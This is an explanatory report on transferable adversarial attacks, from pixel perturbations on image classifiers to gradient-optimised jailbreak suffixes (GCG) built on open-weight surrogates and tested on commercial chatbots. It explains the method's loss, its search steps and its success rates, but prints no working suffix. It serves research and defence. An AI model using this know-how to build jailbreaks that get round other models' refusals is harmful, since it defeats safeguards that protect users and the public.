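# Transferable one-shot adversarial attacks and the role of open-weight models in finding them

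## What is a transferable one-shot adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make an AI model give an output its developer meant to prevent. One example is a photograph with slightly altered pixels that an image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories) puts in the wrong category. Another is a question with an odd string of characters attached, which gets an answer from a chatbot trained to refuse it. Attacks that overcome a refusal in this way are called jailbreaks.

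In a transferable one-shot adversarial attack, the attacker builds an input on one model, the surrogate, and submits it once to another, the target, to fool it. The target typically runs on a company's servers behind a paid interface (an API). If the attack works on the target, it has transferred. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) defines transfer attacks in the same terms. Many other attackers work directly on the target, changing the input after each reply and submitting it again, perhaps thousands of times. Surrogates are easy to get because anyone can download and run an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its learned parameters.

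### Weights, gradients and altered inputs

Those learned parameters, called weights, are the numbers a neural network uses to calculate its output. The network takes in a picture as a list of pixel values, transforms them through many layers of multiplication by weights, and outputs a probability for each category. During training, a program compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples, summarizes the error as a single number (the loss), and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

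Training reduces a network's error by adjusting its weights. To decide how to adjust them, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the input instead. For an image, this gradient shows whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would increase the error, and the attacker changes the pixels accordingly.

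Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to one line, which they named the fast gradient sign method:

altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the weights and J the loss. The term ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, and ε is the most any pixel may change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that the method uses the gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel, then shifts all the pixels at once. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and his co-authors changed every pixel value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture still looks like the same panda to a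 person, but GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon.

Such a small step is enough because its effects add up across pixels. Suppose a network multiplied each of n pixels by a weight of average size m and summed the results. Changing each pixel by ε in the right direction would then move the sum by ε·m·n. With ten times as many pixels, the sum would move ten times as far, even though each pixel still changed by only ε. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like a weighted sum for this reasoning to hold.

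Text can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so an attacker on a language model replaces whole tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. The standard example comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The attack leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a suffix found using gradients from open-weight models. The suffix also led commercial chatbots to answer requests they would otherwise have refused.

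### What the attacker can see

Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so an attacker's options depend on their access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes three levels in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and uses the same interface as ordinary customers. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but lack the weights, or have the weights but not the training data.

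Taken literally, that scheme would class many open-weight models as gray-box, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data. Researchers still commonly describe access to these models as white-box. Anyone with the weights can compute gradients and read the model's internal activations, which gives a tester several advantages over someone with an API key.

Interfaces also differ in how much they return. Some report probabilities, such as 61% stop sign and 30% yield sign, so an attacker can tell whether a small change to the picture helped even when the top label stays the same. If an interface returns only the label, the attacker can't tell until the label changes. NIST counts both as query access, but an attack is harder to improve by trial and error with labels alone.

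Transfer offers a black-box attacker a way round the missing gradients:

1. Obtain a surrogate that does roughly the same job as the target.
2. Compute the altered input on the surrogate, where every weight is visible.
3. Submit the result to the target.

The attack doesn't use the target's own gradients, and it works only if the surrogate and the target share the weakness. The attacker can train the surrogate, either on independent data or on answers collected from the target, or can use a ready-made model. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) states that the supply of fully trained networks under open-source licences made such attacks possible against a target with unknown weights.

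### Transfer between image classifiers, 2013 to 2017

The early experiments used image classifiers that were tiny by present standards, so the attack success rates they reported are not estimates for current systems. However, these experiments introduced most of the ideas and vocabulary still in use.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and made the first measurements of transfer. They split 60,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection into two halves and trained a network with the same layout on each. Then they altered a separate set of test digits by the smallest amount that made the first network misread every one of them. The second network misread 5.9% of the altered digits, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength, so there was only a little transfer.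 Alterations larger than the minimum transferred much better. When their standard deviation was increased from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the second network misread 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for noise.

That method required a slow optimisation for each picture. Goodfellow's one-step formula made attacks fast enough to produce in bulk. With ε set at 0.25, it caused one type of digit network to misread 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%. This was a white-box result, measured on the network that supplied the gradients. The rates were lower when images altered against one network were tested on another. The researchers also trained a hardened network, partly on adversarial examples. Digits altered against the hardened network fooled the original 40.9% of the time, and digits altered against the original fooled the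 hardened network 19.6% of the time.

In both studies, the researchers had trained the source and target models themselves. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a classifier they could not inspect. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network automatically and returned only labels. To build a surrogate, they started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, asked the service to label them, and trained their own network on the answers. They used that network's gradients to find the directions in which its output changed fastest, generated new digits along those directions, had the service label them, and trained again. Over six rounds, the training set grew to 6,400 digits.

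The resulting surrogate classified only 67% of test images correctly, yet MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered to fool the surrogate. With a second surrogate, whose training started from 150 MNIST test digits, the rate was 84.24%. A surrogate evidently need not copy the target accurately, as long as its boundaries between categories are in similar places. The group reported still higher rates against classifiers hosted by Amazon (96.19%) and Google (88.94%), and according to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), those attacks took 800 labelled queries. The same paper reports that attacks also transfer between quite different techniques, such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines.

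The researchers had supplied the training data for the remote classifiers, so these figures don't measure attacks on finished commercial products. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service attacked was one that customers train on their own data, separate from the company's ready-made image recogniser. The attacks also relied on hundreds or thousands of earlier replies from the target.

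In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) needed no replies from the target. Earlier attackers had computed a new alteration for each picture, but this group looked for a single pattern of faint changes, v, that would fool a classifier on most pictures. Formally, v must stay within a size limit ξ, and for a picture x drawn at random, the classifier's label for x + v must differ from its label for x with probability at least 1 − δ. Their algorithm goes through a set of sample photographs one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails on a photograph, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that moves that photograph into another category, then trims the total back to the size limit.

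The study tested six photograph classifiers. The pattern computed on one of them, VGG-19, changed the label of 77.8% of pictures on VGG-19 itself and between 53.6% and 73.5% on the other five. The pattern computed on GoogLeNet transferred less well, changing 78.9% of labels on GoogLeNet but only 39.2% to 46.2% on the others, so the choice of surrogate made a considerable difference. The measure is lenient because any change of label counts, including one from one breed of dog to another.

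*Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, ranks transfer by difficulty. Transfer is easiest between networks with the same architecture trained on different data, harder between different architectures trained for the same task, and hardest between networks with different tasks. Szegedy's two networks for recognizing digits are in the easiest group. The six photograph classifiers belong in the middle group, because they differ in architecture but all sort pictures into the same ImageNet categories.

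### Universal, transferable, one-shot

The terms from this work are easy to confuse. Moosavi-Dezfooli's group called their patterns "doubly universal" because they worked across images and across networks. A later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), explains that such patterns are universal "for their transferability across different images (as opposed to models)". It is clearer to use one word for each property. A universal attack works on many requests or many images. A transferable attack works on models that were not used to build it. In a one-shot attack, the attacker finishes the input beforehand and submits it once, without adjusting it to the target's replies.

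An attack can have any one of these properties and lack the others. The soft prompts that Gupta and colleagues tested, for example, are only universal. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that go directly into a language model ahead of the user's words, so using one requires access to the model's internals. The researchers tuned each soft prompt on a single model until that model complied with a wide range of harmful requests. They found that the soft prompt had almost no effect on other models unless their internal representations were very similar to that model's.

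| Attack | Universal? | Transferable? | One-shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt tuned on one language model, as in Gupta and colleagues | Yes | No | No, since the tuning used the target's own outputs |
| Digit altered on a surrogate that learned from the target's labels, as in Papernot and colleagues | No, each alteration fits one image | Yes | No, because of the earlier queries |
| Invented case: a hand-written prompt that gets one answer from one chatbot at the first attempt and fails on every other model | No | No | Yes |
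| Pattern computed on VGG-19 and added to pictures for GoogLeNet, as in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | Yes | Yes, for 53.6% of pictures | Yes |

In machine learning, "one-shot" often describes a model that learns a task from a single example. This report does not use the term in that sense, or to mean retraining a model on one prompt so that it stops refusing. The attacks covered here do not change the target model's weights, as retraining would.

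An attack that needs only one submission is harder for the operator to notice. Papernot and colleagues observed that an attacker who sends many queries may exceed a quota or attract the operator's attention. An attack prepared elsewhere gives the operator no earlier failed attempts to detect. The number of attempts also affects the reported success rate. If each of 20 variants independently has a 10% chance of working, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so a one-shot rate of 10% and a rate of 88% after 20 tries can describe the same weakness in the same model.

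## How is a single attack optimised to work on several models?

An attacker who plans to submit an input only once gets no feedback from the target while building it, so they develop it entirely on surrogate models. They choose a score for how well a candidate input works on the surrogates, then search for the candidate with the best score. Whether the attack transfers depends heavily on how the score is defined, especially on how many models it covers.

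### The quantity to minimise

Suppose the attacker wants a single suffix that makes chatbots answer requests they would normally refuse. A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. The attacker can therefore choose an opening for the reply, such as a sentence that agrees to the request, and compute how probable that opening is. For one surrogate and one request, the loss is

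Lₖ(rᵢ, s) = −log pₖ(tᵢ | rᵢ, s)

Here s is the suffix, rᵢ is the i-th request, tᵢ is the opening the attacker wants the response to have, and pₖ is the probability the k-th surrogate assigns to that opening, given the request followed by the suffix. The negative logarithm turns high probabilities into low losses. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

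With K surrogates and N requests, the attacker looks for

s* = argminₛ (1 / KN) · Σₖ Σᵢ Lₖ(rᵢ, s)

The two Σ signs add up the losses over all surrogates and requests, dividing by KN gives the average, and "argmin" picks the suffix s* with the smallest average. Zou and colleagues add the losses without dividing, which gives the same suffix because KN is fixed. Averaging over requests favours a universal attack, and averaging over surrogates favours a transferable one.

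In an invented example, suffix A has losses of 0.1, 4.0 and 4.3 on three surrogates, and suffix B has losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.1. An attacker with only the first surrogate would choose A. An attacker with all three would compare the average losses, 2.8 for A and 1.1 for B, and choose B, which is more likely to work on a fourth model.

The loss covers only the opening of the reply because the attacker seldom knows the full answer in advance, and because a full answer would fit only one request. Zou and colleagues relied on a model's tendency to continue with the substance once it has begun by agreeing. They also had the opening restate the request, because with a bare "Sure" the search might find a suffix that made the model drop the request and do something harmless instead. Even so, a low loss does not guarantee a successful jailbreak. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes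 replies that start with the desired opening but then refuse or supply something harmless.

Attacks on images have the same structure, but some raise the loss instead of lowering it. A non-targeted attack raises the average loss on the correct label, and any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack lowers the loss on one particular wrong label. The suffix attack resembles a targeted attack because it is optimised to produce a particular output.

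### Surrogates as training data

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) suggested thinking of this search as training an input on a set of models. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) spelled out the analogy, in which the surrogates are the training examples, the input being optimised is the network's weights, and the unseen target is the test data. Transfer then corresponds to generalisation, a trained network's ability to handle new examples.

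An input tuned on one surrogate model can exploit a quirk of that model. If the input is tuned to lower the average loss over several models, exploiting a quirk of only one does little to lower that average, so the optimisation favours weaknesses the models share. Similarly, a network trained on a thousand photographs of one dog may learn to recognise its collar, while training on photographs of many dogs favours features that dogs share.

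Experiments with image classifiers support the parallel. Dong and colleagues altered each of 1,000 photographs in ten small steps, using networks trained on ImageNet. Photographs altered using a single surrogate fooled a network called Inception v3 between 26.7% and 37.8% of the time, depending on which of three surrogates they used. Averaging the loss over all three surrogates raised the rate to 63.1%, and averaging the networks' raw output scores instead raised it to 72.1%.

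The effect was larger for targeted attacks, which hardly transferred at all from one surrogate. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested them on 100 photographs, each assigned a wrong label. With one surrogate, the other networks gave the chosen label to between 0% and 4% of the altered pictures. With four surrogates, a fifth network gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46%, depending on which network was left out. The second test used larger alterations, which complicates the comparison, although the paper found that larger alterations did not help with only one surrogate.

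Liu and colleagues also sent altered pictures to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. They did not know its model or training data, its labels differed from theirs, and they built the attack without using its replies. By their subjective judgement, Clarifai returned labels close to the one they had chosen for 2% of the pictures built on one surrogate and 18% of those built on four. This is an early example of a one-shot attack on a commercial product, though its success rate was low.

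An attack optimised for its average result across several models can still fail on some of them, because a very good result on one surrogate can make up for a poor result on another. Liu's images produced the chosen label at rates ranging from 63% to 99%, even on the four networks used to build them.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turned the parallel into mathematics. They compare two quantities for an altered image z. One is its average loss on the surrogates at hand, L_E(z). The other is its expected loss over all the models that could have come out of the same kind of training, L_P(z). The attacker wants L_P to be high but can compute only L_E. If z* is the best possible altered image, the "transferability error" of z is the amount by which it falls short:

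L_P(z*) − L_P(z) ≤ 2 · sup |L_P − L_E|

The right-hand side is twice the largest gap between the two losses for any image ("sup" means the largest value). If an attacker closes that gap, their attack is close to the most transferable one available. The argument is similar to the one for opinion polls, where a sample's average approaches the population's average as the sample grows. In Yao's bound, other things being equal, using four times as many surrogates halves the possible error.

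Surrogates are often trained on similar data for similar tasks, so they provide less information about other models than the same number of independent surrogates would. Yao and colleagues account for this with a term that loosens their bound as the surrogates become more dependent on each other. Their basic result also assumes that the target comes from the same population of models as the surrogates, though they describe an extension to cases where it doesn't.

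The experiments testing this theory used small image classifiers. Each attack combined up to 18 surrogates from a pool of 54 networks and targeted a separately trained network. Attack success rose with the number of surrogates. The theory divides transfer into two components, the strength of the attack on the surrogates' average prediction and the disagreement among the surrogates. The disagreement component was roughly a tenth of the size of the other, and sometimes far smaller. The experiments are therefore better evidence for using more surrogates than for using more varied ones. They did not include language models.

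### Why text is harder than images

Every token in a suffix has to come from a fixed vocabulary, so a suffix cannot be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix, the length Zou and colleagues used, could take about 10⁹⁰ forms. About 640,000 suffixes differ from the current one in only a single token, and measuring the loss of each would mean running every surrogate on every request with that suffix.

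The gradient can narrow the search. Inside the model, each token corresponds to a list of numbers called its embedding. The model can calculate with any list of numbers, including one that matches no token, so the attacker can compute a gradient for the embedding at each position in the suffix. If eᵢ is the current token's embedding and eᵥ is that of a possible replacement, then approximately

L(eᵥ) ≈ L(eᵢ) + ∇L · (eᵥ − eᵢ)

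The last term predicts how much the loss would change after the swap. One gradient calculation gives a prediction for every token in the vocabulary, so the attacker can rank all of them with little computation.

The prediction is unreliable because it extends the slope at the current embedding in a straight line, which works for very small moves, while swapping one token for another is a large jump. Xu and colleagues also point out that the ranking mixes direction with distance, so a token whose embedding is far away can rank above one that is better aligned with the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Several later optimisers, including theirs, change the ranking for such reasons. The attacker can use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, and then has to run the models to find out which replacements lower the loss.

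Zou and colleagues called their version of this procedure greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. At a conceptual level, one round goes as follows:

1. For each position in the suffix, compute the gradient of the combined loss over the surrogates and training requests, and use it to list the most promising replacement tokens.
2. Draw a random sample of single-token replacements from those lists.
3. Run the surrogates on each resulting suffix to measure its actual loss.
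4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again from there.

The method is called "greedy" because it takes the best available change in each round without planning ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time. The search begins with one training request and adds the next only after the suffix works on all the earlier ones. Combining gradients across surrogates is simple only if the models divide text into the same tokens. Vicuna and Guanaco, the open-weight chatbots that Zou and colleagues used as surrogates, do so because both are modified versions of Meta's LLaMA.

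GCG built on existing ideas. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also used gradients to shortlist tokens and then tested them, but it chose one position in advance and tried replacements only there. GCG allows changes at any position, and it succeeded much more often with the same number of trial runs. In a test where the model had to output an exact harmful string, GCG succeeded on 88% of strings with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, and AutoPrompt on 25%. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the rates were 57% and 3%. Two methods that search among continuous values and convert the result into tokens had no success on either model.

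Soft prompts avoid the difficulty because the attacker never has to convert the vectors into tokens. Zou and colleagues say such attacks are fairly trivial to construct. But if a chatbot accepts only text, the attacker has to do the harder search for tokens.

### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues first tested whether a suffix would work on requests it had not been tuned on. For each of two models, they tuned one suffix on 25 harmful requests, then tried it on 100 new ones. On the smaller Vicuna model, the suffix succeeded on all 25 training requests and 98 of the new ones. On the Llama 2 chat model, the rates were 88% and 84%. The suffixes were therefore largely universal across requests on the models they were tuned on.

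The transfer test used three suffixes, all optimised on the same 25 requests. Two came from separate runs on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna. The third came from a run on four surrogates, the two Vicuna models and the Guanaco models of the same sizes. The test then covered 388 other harmful requests on five commercial models. A reply counted as a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, a judgement that could involve a human reader.

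The table gives the percentage of the 388 requests that succeeded. "Claude 1" is Claude Instant, a smaller and faster model than the main Claude of the time.

| Target | Request alone | With an instruction to begin "Sure, here's" | Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Three suffixes joined into one | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
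| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 24.2 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 38.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 14.4 | 66.0 |

The last column has the highest figures, but they are not one-shot rates. For each request, the researchers tried the three short suffixes and the joined one until one worked, making up to four submissions to the target. The column for the better of two suffixes has a similar but smaller bias, because the researchers had to test both suffixes to know which was better.

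The columns for the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco and for the joined suffix come closest to a one-shot measurement. On GPT-4 they give 29.1% and 24.2%, compared with 46.9% when an attack counts as successful if any of four attempts works. The joined suffix makes the input longer, but the attacker still prepares it beforehand and sends it once. Joining the suffixes helped a great deal on GPT-3.5 but did slightly worse than the single suffix on GPT-4, because GPT-4 more often failed to interpret the long input and responded with a request for clarification.

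The researchers left randomness on for PaLM 2, collected eight replies to each input, and counted a success if any of the eight complied, so none of the PaLM 2 figures is a one-shot rate. They set the randomness to zero for the GPT and Claude models.

The study's overview of its results gives higher figures for two of the targets, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The table's figures are better to use because the study explains how the researchers counted each one.

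With the Guanaco models added, success on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, but success on GPT-4 fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. The rise fits the idea that more surrogates give a more general attack, but with only one suffix from the larger set, the effect of the extra surrogates can't be separated from luck in the search. The four surrogates were also far from independent, because they all derive from LLaMA. GPT-3.5, the target with the highest success rates, was also linked to the surrogates, because Vicuna's training data included GPT-3.5's replies.

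Claude 2 resisted almost completely. A rate of 1.8% corresponds to seven of the 388 requests.

The attack often did better on open-weight models that had not served as surrogates. The researchers report success rates close to 100% on several of them and a much lower but still appreciable rate on ChatGLM-6B. These figures are for the best of three suffixes on each model. The result for Pythia-12B is weak evidence that the suffixes work, because simply asking that model to begin with "Sure, here's" also worked nearly every time.

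The team also tested GPT-3.5 on the requests for which the suffixes had failed. One researcher had 30 seconds to reword each request and got nearly all of them to work. This shows that an adaptive attacker needed little extra effort at the time, but the researcher already knew which attempts had failed, so the result is not evidence about the one-shot rate.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

A network trained too long on too few examples can memorise them and do worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. An attack can also overfit to the surrogate model it is optimised on. Its loss on the surrogate keeps falling, so the attack appears to be improving, while its success on other models declines.

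Dong and colleagues tested attacks made with Inception v3 as the only surrogate. Photographs altered in a single large step fooled Inception v3 itself 72.3% of the time and three other networks between 25.3% and 28.2% of the time. With ten smaller steps and the same limit on the total change, the rate on Inception v3 rose to 100%, but the rates on the other three fell to between 16.2% and 22.8%. Transfer declined gradually as the number of steps increased from one to ten.

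Their explanation is that networks trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories, but each also has small irregular regions of its own, and a step-by-step search easily ends up in one of these. Liu and colleagues had found an example when they mapped the labels that five networks gave to altered versions of one photograph. VGG-16 had a small hole inside its region of correctly labelled pictures that the other four networks lacked, so a picture in the hole would fool only VGG-16 of the five.

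An attack that takes several steps can still transfer well. Dong and colleagues also tried adding momentum, a standard training technique in which each step partly continues in the direction of the earlier ones. This version still fooled Inception v3 every time, and it fooled the other three networks between 35.6% and 48.8% of the time. Momentum steadied the search and, in their view, helped it escape the irregular regions.

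Text attacks overfit too, even with several surrogates. In the run on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models, Zou and colleagues tracked the suffix's success on black-box models during the search. In the first half of the run, the surrogate loss dropped steeply and success on the black-box models rose. In the second half, the loss fell only slightly and success on the black-box models declined. The main experiment used the suffix with the lowest surrogate loss after 500 rounds, so an earlier suffix from the same run might have transferred better.

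Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) also attribute the limited transfer of optimised suffixes to overfitting in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*. In one example, they deleted tokens one at a time to measure how much each affected the way a model interpreted the request's intent. A GCG suffix accounted for 63% of the total effect on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the surrogate it was optimised on, but only 35% on the 13-billion-parameter version, which refused the request.

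An attacker therefore can't judge when to stop from the surrogate loss alone. Researchers training a model set aside some data and track the error on it. An attacker can similarly leave one model out of the optimisation and test the attack on it. If that model is the target, the attack is no longer one-shot, because the attacker has used the target's replies to choose the input.

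## Why can an attack built on one model fool another?

Consider two models that each take 10,000 inputs, multiply every input by a weight of +1 or −1, and add up the results. An attacker who can see the first model's weights adds 0.01 to each input that the first model weights +1 and subtracts 0.01 from the rest. Each change raises the first model's total by 0.01, so together they raise it by 100.

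The attacker then sends the same altered input to the second model, whose weights they can't see. Suppose 60% of its weights have the same sign as the first model's. Then 6,000 of the changes push its total up and 4,000 push it down, for a net rise of 2,000 × 0.01 = 20. If only 50% of the signs agree, the changes cancel and the total doesn't move. In general, if a share a of the n weights agree in sign and each input changes by ε, the second model's total shifts by

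ε · n · (2a − 1)

A shift of 20 is a fifth of the shift on the first model, but raising and lowering the inputs at random would typically move the total by only about 1. Modest agreement between two models is therefore enough for some transfer. The attacker can also make up for weak agreement by changing the inputs more. A change of 0.05 per input would move the second total by 100. This fits Szegedy's finding that larger alterations transferred better.

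### Why separately trained models agree

The example doesn't explain why two models trained separately would have similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the simple linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier changes little when it is trained on a different sample of the data, so it remains vulnerable in the same directions.

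"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test in which digits altered to fool a deep network were shown to two simpler models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The softmax classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit. The RBF network is much less linear, because it scores a picture by how close it is to a learned centre. When the softmax classifier and the deep network both misclassified a picture, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. Guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits would produce a match about 11% of the time.

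The higher figure for the more linear model supports the proposal. The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret. However, the RBF network agreed with the softmax classifier about as often, and Goodfellow's team took this as a sign that it also behaves partly like a linear model. They acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every mistake that carried over.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation's basic assumption, that a network is linear over the short distance between a picture and its altered version. Many networks are made of exactly linear pieces joined at kinks, so if the assumption held, both pictures would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption. However, transfer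 doesn't require exact linearity. A model's loss can rise steadily along a path with many kinks, and an attack can transfer if both models' losses rise along roughly the same path.

### Overlapping attack directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many such paths two models share in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They looked for orthogonal directions, meaning patterns of change that have nothing in common (their dot product is zero). The gradient gives the most efficient direction, but a less efficient one can still fool the model if the attacker is allowed a large enough change. If a direction needs only a fraction α of the gradient's efficiency to work, at most 1/α² orthogonal directions qualify, rounded down, and there can't be more of them than there are values in the input. For example, α = 0.2 allows up to 25 directions.

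For two simple networks trained on MNIST digits, the group found an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions per digit that fooled the source network, and 24.87 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. These attacks therefore occupy a broad region that the two networks largely share. The overlap was much smaller for two convolutional networks, a type that has long been standard for images. On average, 15.18 directions fooled the source and only 2.24 of these fooled the target, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

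The group also compared the models' decision boundaries, the places where the predicted category changes. Starting from an image of a digit, they measured how far they could change it in a given direction before each model's prediction changed. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either one. This held when they moved towards an adversarial example, towards a real digit of another category, or in a random direction. The models had evidently learned similar boundaries, so an attack that went a little past one boundary would usually cross the other.

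Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, did not move the target's boundary far enough to prevent this. It increased the average gap between the source's and target's boundaries in the adversarial direction from 0.32 to 0.63. Crossing the source's boundary took an average change of 1.64, so crossing both took about 2.27, well within the experiment's limit of 5.

One of their attacks, on models that distinguish 3s from 7s, used no surrogate model. It shifted each picture along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. A person could still read the digits, though a faint trace of the other digit was sometimes visible. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. For this small task, the training data alone was enough to build an attack that worked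 on several models.

Two models can both be easy to fool without being vulnerable to the same attacks. Tramèr's group showed this with a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also multiply pixels together. On unmodified pictures of 3s and 7s, attacks transferred between the models more than 60% of the time. The group then altered two pixels in the centre of each picture so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The quadratic model could use this clue perfectly by multiplying the two pixels, while the linear model could not use it. Small changes still fooled both models, but the changes that fooled one no longer fooled the other.

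Counting shared directions measures how much two models overlap, but it doesn't show what both have learned or why so few directions transferred between the convolutional networks.

### Patterns that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models share real patterns in the data that people overlook. In their framework, a feature is any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

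E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over the data. The feature is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging change δ that the attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. In an invented example, a faint texture is slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. A classifier would gain accuracy by relying on it, and an attacker could add or remove it without visibly changing the picture.

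To test whether such features exist, the researchers altered each training picture slightly until a standard network put it in a different category, then relabelled it with that category. A photograph of a dog might look unchanged but be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on unaltered ones. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new networks should have learned nothing useful.

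On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a new network reached 63.3% accuracy when the researchers had chosen the false labels at random. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. In a harder version, every picture of one category received the same false label, so that, for example, all dogs were labeled as cats. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call real dogs cats, but accuracy was still 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the harder version, compared with 96.6% for normal training. The alterations had evidently added patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the assigned category.

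On this account, an attack transfers when two models have learned the same non-robust features. The researchers trained five network architectures on relabelled pictures made with the network ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned the most from these pictures. This result matches the theory's prediction, though five architectures is a small sample.

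Doubts remain about how much the theory explains. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and they cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built some that don't rely on non-robust features. A network could not learn to classify from those examples, and they didn't transfer. This is consistent with the theory's explanation of transfer, but not with the idea that all attacks use non-robust features. Gabriel Goh found that visible features leaked into the randomly relabelled pictures and could account for a small part of the accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the non-robust patterns are useful features at all, because the relabelled pictures were made with networks trained on labelled data.

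*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks built on adversarially trained networks transferred better than attacks built on ordinary ones. This is harder for the theory to explain, because adversarial training teaches a network to rely less on non-robust features, so attacks built on it might be expected to transfer poorly. The paper argues that adversarially trained networks respond to more general and meaningful parts of a picture, which many other networks also use. Attacks may therefore transfer only between models that share features, but those features don't have to be ones that people overlook.

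### Features that share dimensions

Ilyas's experiments concern the data and say little about how a network stores what it learns from it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose an internal mechanism. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. ResNet-18, for instance, sorts pictures into 1,000 ImageNet categories using a representation of only 512 numbers. Some of the feature directions must then overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

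aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from the others. With three features spread evenly around a circle, for example, each pair has a dot product of −0.5, so raising one feature by 0.2 lowers the reading of another by 0.1. An attacker can combine many of these small effects to change the network's answer.

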